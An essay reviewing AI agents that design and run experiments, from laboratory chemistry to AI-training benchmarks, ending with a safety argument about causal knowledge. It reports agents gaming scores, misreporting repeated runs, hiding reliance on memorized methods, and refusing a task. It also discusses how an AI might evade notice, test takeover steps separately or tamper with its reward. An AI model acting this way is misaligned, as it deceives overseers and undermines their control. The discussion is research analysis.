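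The "AI scientist" that Chalmers credits with a hypothesis is the whole system, and the language model may have contributed little to the hypothesis. Ross King, the study's senior author, had built robot scientists that generated hypotheses and chose experiments long before today's language models. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* describes how the first of them used logic to work out what certain yeast genes do. The experiments the robot chose were significantly more useful than random ones. Running the Chalmers laboratory with only its logical methods would show what the language model adds.

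King expects such systems to take over routine cycles of hypothesis and experiment, while people set priorities and judge the wider significance of the results.

### Semiconductors grown at the first attempt

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of cooperating agents based on Gemini models. It is unrelated to Coscientist, a 2023 system that planned and ran chemical reactions. Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think adapted recipes for three semiconductors to one laboratory's constraints within minutes. The laboratory then grew single-layer sheets of all three, each on the first attempt.

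The model evidently combined prior knowledge with facts about the laboratory, since a recipe that works the first time can't have been corrected after earlier failures. Chemists have published many ways to grow these three materials (MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂), so the model had plenty of prior knowledge to use. Three successes are also a small sample. A method that works only 37% of the time would still succeed on all three attempts about 5% of the time.

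A second project, on MXenes, relied more on trial and error. MXenes are a family of layered materials that chemists usually make by hazardous etching. Co-Scientist designed a safer route for a semi-automated reactor. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that people led this work and gave feedback over 25 rounds. The project produced a layered material that resembles the target, but researchers still need to confirm its atomic structure.

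An agent can make a material without correctly identifying it. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported that their laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Sisson, they later corrected the paper after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

### An ingredient in almost every test

UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, describes a newer Google project with the company Molecule.one that began with a plan that failed. In three days, Gemini 4 Argon and Molecule.one's Maria system produced an idea and a detailed plan for a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks through a carbon-carbon bond. Maria set the conditions for 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan.

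The nitrogen atom did not detach as expected. Chemists then discovered that two ingredients in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI systems had foreseen. One experiment that the AI had proposed left out one of these ingredients and worked. The chemists and the AI systems replaced that ingredient and changed other conditions. The reaction then succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and the final version succeeded in six of seven.

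Here feedback corrected a mistake that prior knowledge had not prevented, though people diagnosed it. The first batch was also poorly designed for finding this mistake. If an ingredient is in every mixture, even thousands of mixtures cannot reveal its effect. If each of the two ingredients had been left out of a tenth of the mixtures, the batch would have contained dozens of tests of the problem instead of one.

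### Bayesian optimization

Laboratories can also choose experiments without a language model, usually by Bayesian optimization. A program uses past results to predict the outcome of every untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests a setting that looks promising or uncertain, adds the result to its data and repeats. Suppose it predicts a yield of 0.50 for one mixture, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.40 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.10. A common rule adds twice the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 0.54 and 0.60, so the program tests the second mixture. The predictions usually come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings give similar results.

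The method searches for the best setting without requiring an explanation of why it is best. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes using it to find conditions for growing gallium oxide, a semiconductor for high-voltage electronics. A machine deposited films, measured an optical sign of defects and chose the next conditions from the results. The researchers then fitted a separate model to the data to extract rules. Four growth settings acted mostly independently, except that the effect of temperature depended on the amount of oxygen. The program required little knowledge of chemistry but relied on trial and error, unlike Gemini's recipes, which worked without any.

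Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found that language model agents did worse than two classical methods, Gaussian-process optimization and linear bandits, at finding genes whose alteration had a particular effect and molecules with a desired property. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from experiments that included optimizing code. Language models used their prior knowledge well but were weak at open-ended search, and feedback could even make them less stable on unfamiliar problems.

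Combining a language model with Bayesian optimization often works better than using either alone. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reviews several systems that do this. In one, a language model's hypotheses gave Bayesian optimization a better starting point. The combination beat Bayesian optimization alone, although the language model by itself did as well or better in some settings. In another, an agent ran the optimization program and could change the program's set-up along the way. This system beat both a language model alone and standard Bayesian optimization on tests of chemical reactions.

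This division of labour resembles that in causal discovery, where agents did well to leave the inference to a formal algorithm. The language model supplies general knowledge, such as which ingredients are worth trying, and the program tracks what the results imply. GPT-5's protein mixtures would be a good test of this approach, because a program could search the same reagents with the same robots.

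### False and missing results

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the agents used their results at all. They shuffled the results, so that one gene or molecule might receive another's outcome. The agents did just as well as with the true results, which suggests that their choices came from prior knowledge. A hybrid method did better by combining the model's suggestions with a rule that tests candidates similar to one another.

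*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) uses a related standard, in which an agent passes only if shuffling the results changes its choices. This standard is easier to meet because an agent could respond to every result without benefiting from any of them.

More recent models do benefit from experimental feedback. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested language models on CRISPR screens, in which researchers alter genes to find "hits", the genes that affect a chosen property of the cells. The models selected genes over several rounds, and every model did worse without feedback on which of its earlier choices had been hits.

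The older finding that agents ignore feedback therefore no longer holds in general. But AssayFormer, a model trained specifically to use such feedback, still did better than the language models. It performed poorly without results and improved greatly with them. Prior training in learning from experiments evidently still helps.

In a hybrid system, it can be hard to tell which part is learning. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a system that maintains a set of hypotheses based on past results and uses them to guide its search. On a task about retinal cells grown from stem cells, the researchers shuffled the results given to the part that maintains the hypotheses. The final outcome was slightly better with true results, but early progress was faster with shuffled ones, and both differences could be due to chance. The parts that predict outcomes and refine candidates had the true results throughout,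 so the system as a whole could learn from experiments even if its written hypotheses contributed nothing.

### When the notes suggest one cause and the measurements another

In real laboratories, contrary evidence often comes from a new measurement that supports a different explanation from the one in the laboratory's notes. It rarely looks like shuffled data. Wan and Zhu (2026) created the 52 tasks in *TwinLab-Bench* from the records of real laboratories. The agent receives a laboratory's notebooks, data and provisional conclusions as they stood at a certain point. It then designs experiments in its own words, within a budget, and reports its explanation of what is happening.

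A second agent simulates the laboratory. It looks up the real result if the laboratory ran that experiment, and otherwise calculates one with programs based on the laboratory's data. When Wan and Zhu hid the results for some recorded conditions and had the programs predict them, the median error was 0.74% for conditions between known ones and 2.47% for conditions outside their range.

Wan and Zhu tested whether agents follow the evidence by changing the true state of the laboratory while leaving the notes unchanged. The agent's conclusion matched the new state in 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict. In the ninth, it got only the direction right, and in the tenth, its conclusion fitted the new state but it had not verified it. In an eleventh case, the agent never tested the part that had changed. This is fairly good evidence that current agents revise their conclusions when they obtain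 contrary results, though the sample is small.

Memory is unlikely to explain the agents' successes. Without tools or data, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled none of the 52 conclusions and worked out only two. It also passed no task when it had no budget for experiments, but that may be partly because the scoring gives credit for evidence the agent collects during the run.

Opus 5.5 also made good decisions that it had not planned. Before each run it wrote a plan, and Wan and Zhu checked whether the plan included the decisions that mattered most. Opus 5.5 earned 87% of the available marks on decisions it had planned in full and 62% on those missing from the plan.

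The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100 overall, and Opus 5.5 scored 40, whereas a route taken from the experts' own records scored 98. An agent gets zero for a task if it misses full credit on any essential point.

Wan and Zhu traced 16 of Opus 5.5's zero scores to their causes:

| Cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accepted an explanation without testing it | 7 |
| Chose a procedure on weak early evidence | 4 |
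| Used up a scarce material before testing | 1 |
| Misread the results or reported them badly | 4 |

Most of these failures happened because the agent had not run the test that would have contradicted its conclusion. Only 8 of 21 failed runs had used at least 90% of their budget, and doubling the budget turned just two failures into passes.

In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, found nothing wrong and ruled them out. But it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount.

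## Agents that experiment on the training of AI models

An agent that tries to improve the training of AI models works with code and data, so it uses up no physical samples and can repeat any experiment. But a training run can take hours on an expensive processor, and two runs of the same code often get slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers. The agent has to decide which runs are worth doing and whether a small improvement is real.

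General knowledge helps an agent a lot, because researchers have published thousands of papers on training methods. But the agent can't learn from any paper which web pages will best train one particular model, so it has to find out by experiment.

### How TasteVal measures efficiency

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but they published a similar, unused one. That task supplies about 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The researcher chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model, which has to predict good-quality text in all nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool holds 1.21 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first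 experiment gives every language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu pages four or five times.

The model under test only describes experiments in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports the result. The scores therefore depend mainly on how well the model chooses and interprets experiments, and less on its programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time. The model sees its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from a hidden set.

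The 24 experts used the same coding agent and budget but designed their experiments without AI help. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

The efficiency figure is the processor time the expert needed to reach a certain score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They charge the weaker attempt its full 40 hours and the stronger one only the hours it took to reach that score:

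| Example | Expert's hours | Model's hours | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours | 40 | 20 | 40/20 = 2 |
| The expert passes the model's final score after 10 hours | 10 | 40 | 10/40 = 0.25 |

A model's average efficiency is the geometric mean over its attempts at each task (usually six) and then over the tasks. A model with an efficiency of 8 on one task and 0.5 on another would average √(8 × 0.5) = 2.

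This rule does not count how far a model finishes above the expert. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models' efficiency with that of Claude Opus 5.0 and multiply the ratio by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. For example, a model twice as efficient as Opus 5.0 would score 2.3 if Opus 5.0 were 1.15 times as efficient as the experts.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest efficiency, 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because a model's efficiency often differs greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because it measures the model's average attempt against the best of about three experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

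The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mostly in how soon they reach a good result.

### Fewer experiments through better predictions

An agent that can predict an experiment's result does not need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results of the same attempt. The baseline was a simple guess that the next score would equal the last one. They estimate that models have closed half the gap between the baseline's error and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

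Thinking more between experiments may also help. When the researchers made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon a run. Its efficiency rose by 38%, though the gain could be due to chance.

In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring rule and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted this version. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt, but Opus 4.5 usually took the test data from its training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly.

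None of the 540 final submissions that a language model classified for the study contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted a single known recipe and 8% changed a component. The tasks therefore reward skilful use of existing ideas, and 40 hours on one processor may leave little room for anything else. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes choosing a research problem from choosing how to approach it. TasteVal tests only how well a model does the second.

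### Reducing ten alignment failures by trial and error

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a clear score and much shorter experiments. The agents tried to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents based on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other four. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

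A method's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves. If a model behaves well in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this score over three to five benchmarks. Closing 50%, 50% and 0% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a mean of zero, so a method had to improve results on all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

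The agents' scores rose for all ten failures, but the agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The researchers therefore tested the top method for each failure on a benchmark the agents had never seen. These methods all beat the original model, so the improvements were not just luck.

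Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea, covering seven of the failures in total. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, so the agents' advantage may come more from trial and error than from better ideas. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest either.

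Most of the methods built on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a method from 2023. The researchers removed parts of the sycophancy set-up to test their effect. Without a prepared survey of the literature, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When the agents could not see one another's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition had only one run, so this is weak evidence that the agents gained from both prior knowledge and shared results.

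Agents may also be able to do this for models stronger than themselves. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to reduce.

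### Inventing a training method

A clear score was not enough when agents had to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a method for post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text, that beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of processor time, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access.

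Epoch AI compared the results of the two agents, Sol and Fable 5, with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also slowed training considerably. Sol achieved only 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of its method. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

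Fable 5 does well at improving a familiar kind of system. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that it beat the speed record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one processor, though it also led at exploiting loopholes in the task.

Epoch AI's standard is demanding because the researchers chose SDPO after it had worked, whereas many human projects with the same aim presumably failed. A fair comparison with people would give several human teams the same starting point and budget. The result also covers only one invention, so it can't show how often agents would find others.

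### When the model already knows the answer

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, achieved the highest score. But its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It based its method on a partial version of SDPO without saying so, and it searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye conclude that its score came mostly from memory.

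Astra's lead over Sol therefore has at least two possible explanations. Astra is a stronger model, which may have made it better at experimenting, and it had also seen the answer. Astra's later training date is a confounder because newer models tend to be more capable and also know more recent papers. An agent that discovers a method could get the same final score as one that remembers it and uses a few experiments to get it working.

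Researchers could separate the two by giving the same model the task with and without the paper. Epoch AI did this with Fable 5, which failed to match SDPO even with the paper. Claude Fable 5.1, which probably knew SDPO from training, tried to implement it but gave up after several negative results. These failures are easier to interpret than Astra's success, because knowing the answer should have helped. They suggest that these models also have difficulty carrying out an idea, even when they do not have to think of it.

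Testing whether a newer model can discover something requires an answer that is not in its training data. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason. Checking afterwards what a model remembers is less reliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noted that the post's check had classified a December 2025 paper as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been released two months before the paper.

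### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data differ from those a model has learned to handle. Agents based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for processors. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

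Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did almost all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The original researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. One of the researchers, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

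A negative result from a weak test is little reason to abandon an idea. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 30% of working methods and 5% of useless ones. An agent that was 50% confident in a method before the test should still be 42% confident after a negative result (0.35 / 0.825). It should usually run a larger test before giving up.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they could have run larger tests, much like the CausaLab agents that stopped before checking their hypotheses. An AI reviewer that they could consult never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments.

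Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that reduced all ten alignment failures, and its efficiency on TasteVal was 0.84, close to that of the best experts. Its weaker results here are probably due more to the kind of task than to a general inability to run experiments. An agent can use a score to compare two methods, but on an open question it has to decide for itself what would count as progress and whether a test was good enough to support a conclusion.

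The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards negative findings when their ideas failed. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, although Sol found a real dataset in which the data had shifted. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

A later benchmark, FrontierML, also lets agents devise their own experiments and measures of success. It gives them 12 hours for each of 25 machine-learning problems. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested fell short of the benchmark's target.

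### Real improvements and lucky runs

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and accept an improvement that is only noise. In TasteVal, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

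Ignorance of noise was only part of the problem in Epoch AI's test. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs to get a lucky score, and their written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

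Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misrepresentation in their agents' papers. Those agents had no numerical score to raise, which may have removed the reason to cheat, but the sample is too small to tell.

### Who has the ideas at OpenAI

Company records provide broader but less controlled evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how the company's own researchers use agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also reports that agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but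 still struggled with research judgment and planning experiments.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, but some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, while another had thought of the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

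## Whether a model without causal training is safer when it can experiment

In many of the tests described so far, agents found out by experiment what their training had not taught them. This weakens an argument that passive training makes a model safer. The argument has four steps:

1. Records of what happened do not settle what an action would cause.
2. An agent needs to know what its actions would cause in order to plan well.
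3. A model trained only on records will therefore plan badly in unfamiliar situations.
4. A model that plans badly can do less harm.

Different people defend different steps of the argument, often for other purposes. The claim about records is Pearl's, and it needs qualifying because text also records other people's interventions. Mistaking a correlation for an effect is called "causal confusion". In the website example, a model that makes this mistake might advise an engineer to cut workers even if the true structure is the fork.

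Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says that a system engages in "agentic planning" if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans, using models of the world that represent how its actions lead to outcomes. The system selects actions whose outcomes rate well against its objectives. Carlsmith uses this definition to pick out systems that might seek power over people. Such a system would also need advanced capabilities and "strategic awareness", which means that its models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power. For example, it could judge about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

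Passive training may not keep a model from acquiring strategic awareness, because much of the relevant knowledge is general and people have written about it at length. The model cannot read about local facts, such as who monitors a particular system and how often, but these are the facts that experiments are best at supplying.

Holden Karnofsky, whom the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expected a very capable tool to be "far more safe" than an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user, whereas an agent would work out the route and then act on it. The tool would be safer because it leaves the action to a person, not because it knows less. Google Maps is useful because it predicts fairly well how long each route would take.

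Gwern argues that ignorance can be dangerous. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of those mistakes, and a model trained on the records may be "dumb as soon as it goes outside of routine use". Bad planning prevents only the harms that require good planning, and it makes accidents more likely.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of the claim that good planning requires causal knowledge. In their set-up, an agent observes some variables and makes a decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret, δ, is the expected reward of the best possible policy minus the agent's own expected reward. The environment can shift, for example because someone fixes a variable or adds a constant to it, and some shifts apply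 one of several such changes at random.

Suppose we know what the agent would decide after every such shift, and its regret never exceeds δ. By the theorem, we can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward, for almost all tasks of this type. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its error grows in proportion to δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

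A bet on the website's response time, C, shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. The agent can accept the bet and receive C − 2, or refuse and receive nothing. It knows that an engineer will set the number of workers, A, to 10 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. In the chain, C averages 4p, so the agent should accept whenever p is above 0.5. In the fork, C averages 0 whatever p is, so the agent should always refuse.

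An observer who sees the agent switch from refusing to accepting at p = 0.5 can calculate that, according to whatever the agent is relying on, setting A to 10 raises C by 2/0.5 = 4. An agent with regret of up to 0.4 might switch anywhere between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, so the observer could infer only that the effect is between 3.3 and 5.

The theorem applies no matter how the agent was trained, but Richens and Everitt interpret it for agents that have to adapt without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor cannot make random decisions to see what happens, so must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms are related.

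Before its first test, an agent that can experiment may not know whether the website is a chain or a fork, so its regret is high and the theorem does not apply to it. After enough tests, its decisions may meet the theorem's condition. The theorem then implies that the weights and the history together contain a causal model. The agent "must have learned" this model, in the theorem's terms, but not necessarily in training, because the part about this website may be entirely in the history. If someone deleted the history, the same weights would no longer meet the condition.

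Richens and Everitt make a similar point about transfer to new settings, which requires the causal structure to be identifiable from the training data combined with any data from the new setting. Adding a few interventions to the website's logs makes that structure identifiable.

The theorem requires low regret under every shift of this kind to every variable in the environment, which is far more than an agent would need to do harm. An agent that copes with fewer shifts may have a much less complete causal model. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This includes the bet, but not running the website or an experiment. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to tasks where the decision does affect the environment.

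According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that pursues only immediate results can act optimally without learning how its actions change the state of its environment. Good performance on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has the knowledge that long plans require.

### The trained model and the deployed system

The argument that a model is safer without causal training uses what the model learned in training to predict how it will behave once deployed. This works only if the system learns nothing about the effects of its actions after deployment. An agent with fixed weights can still learn about those effects within minutes by running a test and reading the result.

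Carlsmith's definition of a planner fits the deployed system better than the trained model. A planner need not keep learning after training, and it can consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify, because it is not choosing its output to further an objective. The same model might qualify when a program gives it a goal, executes its commands and returns the results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that suitable software can make even a model trained only to predict human text behave as if it had goals.

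Gwern argues that learners that choose their own data can be expected to overtake passive ones, because they can concentrate on what they do not yet know, while passive learners get many examples that add nothing to what they know.

Suppose a server crashes above some load between 0 and 100% of its capacity, and we want to find the limit to within 0.1 percentage points. If we have only records taken at random loads, we need on the order of 1,000 of them. An agent that chooses the loads can try 50% first, then 25% or 75%, and halve the range each time. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a result for a simple problem of this type, in which choosing the examples can reduce the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

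Gwern also cites AlphaGo, a Go program that reached about the level of a professional by learning from records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. However, AlphaGo's weights changed as it played, and most of the other systems in the essay also update their weights. A model with fixed weights can still benefit from choosing its own data, but only if it chooses well, and many of the agents in the causal-discovery tests did not.

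Gwern adds that an agent can always do what a tool does by not acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This holds only if the agent can identify when not to act.

### When a test does damage

The agent that halved the range would crash the server in about five of its ten tests. Whether that matters depends on the server. If a crash costs a few seconds, the agent can ignore it, but if the server controls a hospital's equipment, even one crash may be too many. The number of tests the agent needs rises steeply as the number of crashes it can afford falls:

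| Crashes the agent can afford | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Any number | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 999 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

An agent that is allowed only one crash has to start at a low load and raise it by 0.1 points at a time. It then needs about as many tests as a passive learner needs records, so it loses the advantage of choosing its own data. If no crash is acceptable, the agent can never locate the limit, and it risks a crash each time it tries a higher load.

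Other obstacles slow an agent down without stopping it. It may lack permission to change anything, or have to wait a day for each result. People may also notice what it is doing. If each test has a 5% chance of attracting attention, independently of the others, an agent has a 36% chance of running 20 tests unnoticed and an 8% chance of running 50. This protection depends on someone watching who can tell a suspicious test from ordinary work.

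The most dangerous plans may be the hardest to test in advance. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that wanted to take control from people would have to wait until it had a workable plan, because people might shut it down if they discovered what it was doing. It could not try the whole plan and then start again, so a gap in its causal knowledge could ruin its only attempt. This is probably the best remaining support for the safety argument.

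This support is limited, however. Bengio and colleagues draw the more worrying conclusion that the AI would hide its intentions and gather power while it waited. They also think an AI might correctly predict the result of something it had never tried. An AI that had never interfered with its own reward could still learn enough about computers and machine learning by reading to work out that changing the stored reward would give it a perfect score.

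An agent may also be able to test the parts of a plan separately. A plan with five independent steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds 59% of the time. If the agent can practise each step until it is 99% reliable, the plan succeeds 95% of the time, even if the agent has never tried the whole plan. This estimate would be too optimistic if the steps interfered with one another.

### Simulations, small trials and similar systems

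An agent that cannot safely experiment on a system may be able to experiment on a substitute. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that an AI test any newly invented laboratory procedure on a computer before carrying it out.

How much an agent can learn from a simulation depends on where the simulation's causal structure came from. An exact copy of a program has the same structure as the original, so tests on the copy reveal real effects, but there are no exact copies of a hospital, a market or a person. An agent that builds a simulator from the website's logs could build it as a chain or as a fork, and either version would reproduce the logs perfectly. Running the simulator would show what follows from the agent's assumption, but not whether the assumption is true.

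Small trials on the real system do reveal its structure, but they need more data. In the website's chain, setting A to 10 raises the average response time by 4, and an engineer needs about 21 readings before that rise is twice its standard error. Setting A to 1 raises it by 0.4, and the engineer needs about 2,100 readings, a hundred times as many for a change one tenth the size. Small trials can also miss a threshold. Raising a server's load from 10% to 11% won't show that it crashes at 80%.

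Experience with other systems helps if they really are similar. In the physics puzzles, lessons from easier levels improved an agent's results on the catapult level, but lessons from the catapult level itself improved them much more. Richens and Everitt explain that such transfer can fail because it involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. To apply what it learned on one website to another, an agent has to know which causal links the two share, and it may not be able to work that out from the logs.

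Still, an agent may be able to repeat an action that can happen only once to each target. A system can lose a particular customer's trust for the first time only once, but if it talks to millions of customers, it could try a different approach with each of them. It might then learn quickly about actions that are irreversible for each customer.

These substitutes therefore weaken the safety argument most for software and for systems with many similar copies, and least for a unique system with a sudden point of failure.

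### A Scientist AI and the people who run its experiments

Bengio and colleagues propose the opposite approach to safety. They would give an AI as much causal knowledge as possible and no goals, rather than the ability to act and no causal knowledge. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain a set of observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is correct.

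Bengio et al. argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to affect the world to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps its intelligence but has no goals and a greatly restricted ability to act. It trains on a fixed dataset and changes only its own parameters, so its training never rewards it for changing the world.

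A model's goals seem a sounder basis for safety than its lack of causal knowledge, because experiments can fill gaps in knowledge more easily than they can supply goals. For example, a test can show an agent that load affects response time, but not that it should want fast responses.

A Scientist AI that read only the website's logs should still keep both the chain and the fork as possible theories, because they are Markov equivalent. If it considered them equally likely, it would report a 50% chance that setting A to 10 raises the response time by 4 and a 50% chance that it does nothing. It could also calculate that setting A would distinguish the two theories. Somebody would then have to set A, record the result and add it to the data.

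Bengio and colleagues say that predictions of this kind can be turned into experimental designs, so science would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. They describe the system as a tool for human scientists. The proposal therefore assumes that people, or machines under their control, will carry out the experiments and report the results accurately.

Some laboratories already divide the work this way. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats proposing, executing and validating an experiment as separate responsibilities. Google's Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, while expert scientists guided the work and decided which suggestions to prioritize for tests on cells. ChemAgents, by contrast, physically carried out six multistep chemistry tasks, and then a seventh in a new laboratory.

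Requiring a person to approve each experiment slows fast experiments proportionally more than slow ones. Gwern notes that if a person accounts for half of the time a process takes, even a much faster AI can at most double its speed. An hour for approval adds only 5% to a 20-hour reaction, but five minutes for approval makes a 10-second software test take 31 times as long. Developers of coding agents therefore have a much stronger incentive than chemists to remove the person.

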